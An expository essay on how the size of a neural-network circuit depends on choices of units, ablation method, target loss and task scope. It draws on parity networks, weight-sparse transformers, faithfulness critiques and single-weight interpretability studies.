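A researcher who wants to measure a circuit has to make four choices before the search begins.

1. Choose a task and a set of inputs that represent it.
2. Choose what counts as a unit, for example an MLP neuron.
3. Choose how to ablate a unit, which means removing its influence. Zero ablation sets its activation to 0, and mean ablation fixes it at its average over some reference data.
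4. Choose a target, such as a loss of at most 0.15.
5. Search for the smallest set of units that reaches the target after ablation of all the others.

A network with thousands of units has too many subsets to test them all. Some researchers rank the units by a quick estimate of importance and keep the top k, and others train an on-off switch for each unit. The result is the smallest set the search found, so a smaller one may exist.

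Reaching the target shows that the circuit is sufficient. To check that it is also necessary, researchers ablate only the circuit and see whether the behaviour breaks down.

### Parity networks after grokking

Merrill and colleagues measured how many neurons their sparse-parity networks needed to give exactly the same answers after pruning as before. That number fell by orders of magnitude when the networks grokked, ending at 6 or 8 of 1,000.

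They explain these two numbers by constructing networks by hand. Eight neurons are enough if each responds to one pattern of the three relevant entries. Six are enough if two neurons cover three patterns each and the other four respond to one pattern each. But a reviewer showed them that four neurons can also do it. If X is the sum of the three entries, the formula

1 + 2 ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

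gives −1, 1, −1 and 1 for X = −3, −1, 1 and 3, which is the right answer each time. (The constant 1 takes up the fourth neuron.) None of the trained networks found this solution. The size of a circuit therefore describes the solution that training found, which may be larger than the task requires.

Ranking neurons by the size of their incoming weights, as Merrill and colleagues did when pruning, can also inflate the count. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes that size without changing the network's output. An unimportant neuron with large incoming weights and tiny outgoing ones would stay in the circuit until late in the pruning.

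Newer counts for parity are similar. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, added mechanisms such as homeostasis, which regulates neuron activity. In the best runs, about 7.2 to 7.4 neurons remained in the active part of the network, compared with an average of 6.8 in the five runs of Merrill and colleagues.

In modular addition, the effective number of neurons depends heavily on the training method. Sager and colleagues also trained networks with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer instead of 256, and found an effective number of 332 with ordinary training and 2,046 with credit equalisation. They report that the pruned circuit for the same algorithm varies several-fold in size with the training configuration.

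Two networks with the same accuracy can also have circuits of different sizes because one trained for longer. *MINAR* (2026) studies a small network that learns the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm. The whole network did well on unseen data after about 1,000 epochs, but its final circuit did so only after about 3,000. A penalty on the size of the weights kept removing connections after the network had generalised. In another example, the minimal circuit did not appear until around epoch 18,000.

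### Transformers with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the number kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights was non-zero. Like the L0 of many SAEs, this fraction was set by the experimenters, so the informative result is the effect on the circuits.

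The nodes in these circuits are very small. A node is an MLP neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a single coordinate that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. One neuron that reads from one coordinate and writes to one coordinate makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a string, and another is to recognise whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they trained an on-off mask over the nodes to minimise both the task loss and the number of nodes kept, and mean-ablated the nodes that the mask switched off. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right answer. Because the search is sensitive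 to its settings, they ran it 256 times for every combination of model and task.

At any given target loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Their main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs feeding 100 neurons. A dense model has 10,000 edges between them, while a model with 1 in 100 weights non-zero might have about 100 edges for the same number of nodes. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three English-language tasks and counted nodes. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of the tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models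 did, and by a smaller margin. Counting edges therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, but the factor of 16 may not hold for nodes or for other tasks.

### The string-closing circuit

The circuit that Gao and colleagues describe in most detail closes strings, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
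2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next.

Gao and colleagues also counted all the edges that connect the main parts of three circuits to the rest of the model.

| Behaviour | Main parts | Edges to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 |
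| Counting nested brackets | 6 channels | 283 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The string-closing circuit uses only 9 of its 41 edges, so its parts may also do other things. Gao and colleagues looked at activations on all the training text and found that some nodes still had exactly one meaning, but others did not. One node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, though they say they picked it because it was unusually clean. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. A neuron can therefore look specialised on a task with two possible answers without being specialised in general. The kurtosis of the activations rose with weight sparsity, but kurtosis doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has.

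The bracket circuit shows how much a circuit's reported size can depend on how it was simplified. Its published diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but Gao and colleagues removed redundant parts by hand, rescaled two nodes to compensate, and left out another 59 attention channels and neurons.

The diagram still led to a successful prediction. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because it concerns inputs not used in the pruning.

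### When a small circuit misleads

Drori also found that the search can produce circuits that do not reflect how the model works. In one test, the circuit had to respond to male names with "is" and to female names with "when", which makes no sense as English. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

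A search for a circuit of 30 units among 10,000 has more than 10⁸⁷ sets to choose from, and some of them may produce the desired output by accident. The nonsense task is therefore a useful control, since a circuit for a real task is more convincing if it is much smaller than one for a nonsense task.

Other tests compared the pruned circuits with the original model.

- In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, although in the original model it attended strongly to the name.
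- Some nodes responded to different things before and after pruning.
- Drori pruned a model 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near 0. The original model's average was 0.81.

Part of the problem is normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so the last normalisation step amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes can have a much larger effect than they originally did. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

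These tests used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. On the pronoun task, mean ablation gave a circuit of about 100 nodes. Drori suspects that the larger circuits may have been more faithful to the model. The results therefore count less against the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who used mean ablation, than against treating the smallest circuit as the best one. A commenter on the post suggests ablating random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the remaining nodes, so that a circuit passes only if it works whatever the rest of the model does.

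### Linking sparse and dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of leading models. Instead, they tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block. Training rewarded accurate translation and also required each model to keep predicting well when given translated activations from the other.

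Gao and colleagues then changed one node in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. Changing the node for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second task, changing a node for lines that begin with words such as "while" raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply. Both nodes were hand-picked and the models were small, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The results show that the dense model contains a direction with the expected effect, but not that it uses a circuit as small as the sparse model's.

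In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, without training a second model. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. On GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, their circuits reached the same levels of sufficiency and necessity with fewer edges than those from competing methods.

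Replacing part of a model may change its predictions, so they normally compare circuits only if the losses before pruning differ by at most 0.001. Otherwise, one method could appear to need a smaller circuit because it only has to reproduce a worse model.

### Descriptions of single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description can capture when a weight matters across all of a model's text. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write 100 short Python functions meant to identify those places.

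To score a function, they measured four losses: L₀ for the intact model, L₁ with the weight removed everywhere, L_in with the weight restored only where the function applies, and L_out with it restored only elsewhere. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_in − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀),

inverse = 1 − (L_out − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀), and

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

For instance, if removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it where the function applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. The function must apply to no more than half of all positions, because one that applied everywhere would have perfect recovery without describing anything. A function that applied to a random half of the positions would score about 0.5.

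A weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75. The strictest version of the test, called the robust rate, required the average score on ten new pieces of text to be reliably high.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed on new text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
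| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only non-zero weights. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which doesn't match the sparse models' figures in any of the three columns.

The share of Pythia-70M's weights that pass falls from 12.0% to 0.4% as the test gets stricter, which shows why new text matters. However, Pythia-70M is a poor control for sparsity because it was trained on varied text, while Gao and colleagues' model was trained on Python. Drori's two models have the same architecture and were trained on the same simple stories, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is better evidence that sparsity helps.

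Even that comparison mixes how specialised a weight is with how much it affects the loss. Weights with a large effect on the loss were the most likely to pass the test, and the dense models had hardly any of them. A dense model may spread one function over many weights, each with an effect too small to measure reliably. Such weights could fail the test even if each mattered only in one kind of context.

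The rates also depend on which language model writes the functions and how much text a function can use. Changing the language model moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four tested models stayed the same. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function that could use only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. The percentages are therefore more useful for ranking models than for measuring how much of a model people can understand.

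A single weight can also be more specialised than the neuron it feeds. For example, one neuron in the model of Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, while its nine non-zero incoming weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Which units to count

Merrill and colleagues count hidden neurons, and Gao and colleagues count several kinds of node. The table applies both conventions to the hand-built parity networks, with the three relevant inputs and the output as nodes.

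| Circuit | MLP neurons | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| Parity with eight neurons | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| Parity with six neurons | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Parity with four neurons | 4 | 8 | 13 |

The string-closing circuit is the smallest by neurons or edges, but ties for the largest by nodes. The parity figures assume ideal networks. A trained parity network can have small non-zero weights on the 37 irrelevant inputs, and counting those would raise the number of edges in an eight-neuron circuit from 32 to 328.

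Researchers can match the units by counting only MLP neurons in both kinds of network, but this ignores attention, which performs much of the computation in the string-closing circuit. A small transformer is a better comparison for a language model than a network with one hidden layer, because it has the same kinds of unit. The choice of unit matters a great deal even within one language model, as Arora and colleagues found when they compared MLP neurons with the blocks' outputs.

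### Ablation and target in one example

The eight-neuron parity network is simple enough that we can calculate how the other choices affect its circuit. Suppose each neuron outputs 1 on its own pattern and 0 on the other seven. Four neurons have an outgoing weight of +1 and four have −1, and the network's answer is the sign of the weighted sum of the neurons' outputs.

With zero ablation, removing any neuron leaves a total of 0 on its pattern, which is not an answer, so the circuit needs all eight neurons. With mean ablation and equally likely patterns, an ablated neuron is fixed at 1/8, so ablating the four negative neurons adds −1/2 to every total. The total is then +1/2 on the positive neurons' patterns and −1/2 on all the others, so a circuit of only four neurons gets every answer right.

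If the task is narrowed to inputs whose second and third relevant entries are always +1, only two of the eight patterns occur, and the network only has to report the first entry. Under zero ablation, the circuit needs the two neurons for those patterns. Under mean ablation, with averages taken over all the original inputs, one positive neuron is enough. The averages of the other seven add up to 3/8 − 4/8 = −1/8, which gives the right answer whenever the remaining neuron is inactive.

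| Inputs | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| All eight patterns | 8 neurons | 4 neurons |
| Two patterns | 2 neurons | 1 neuron |

The circuit's size varies by a factor of eight, although the network is the same. Mean ablation gives smaller circuits than zero ablation here, but the reverse was usually true in Drori's models, so there is no general way to convert a count from one method to the other.

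The circuit's size also depends on the target. Merrill and colleagues trained their networks with the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the total times the right answer, or 0 if that is negative. The full network has a loss of 0, while the four-neuron circuit has a loss of 0.5 even though it gets every answer right. With a target loss of 0.15, mean ablation would again need all eight neurons.

Researchers can fairly easily use the same ablation method in both kinds of network, but setting an equivalent target loss is harder. Guessing gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 on a task with two possible answers and 4.73 on modular addition with 113, so a loss of 0.15 is a much larger improvement over guessing in modular addition. Requiring the pruned network to give the same answers as the original avoids this problem, but ignores how confident the network is in those answers.

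### Everything a network does, or one narrow task

Differences in scope are the most serious obstacle to comparing circuit sizes. A parity or modular-addition circuit has to handle everything the network learned to do. The string-closing circuit only has to choose between two tokens in one kind of context, while the rest of the model handles all other Python code. Even if both circuits had about ten parts, the two networks would not necessarily be equally compact.

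One solution is to give the small network an equally narrow task. For addition modulo 113, a researcher could test it only on pairs whose sum is 0 or 4 and have it choose between those two answers. The network of Nanda and colleagues needs several frequencies to separate all 113 answers clearly, but at frequency 14 alone the scores of 0 and 4 differ by about 2, the largest difference possible. The 44 neurons that share this frequency, out of 512 in the layer, might therefore be enough for the narrow task.

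Another solution is to train a larger transformer on exactly defined tasks, as Sheng and Fu (2026) did in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. Their models have about 416 million parameters and learn to predict the next step of a logical proof. Four of the tasks need a single rule and five combine several. Sheng and Fu ranked models with different training histories by circuit size, measured as a fraction of all candidate units. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention. However, whether two models appeared to use the same attention heads depended on how Sheng and Fu broke ties between heads with equal scores.

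The same experiments suggest that combining the circuits for narrow tasks does not produce the full circuit for a broader one. The circuits for combined rules included components missing from the single-rule circuits. In a sparse model, ablating those components lowered accuracy on the combined tasks but left accuracy on the single-rule tasks largely intact. Even a complete collection of small circuits like the one for closing strings could therefore miss parts that a language model needs when it combines those skills.
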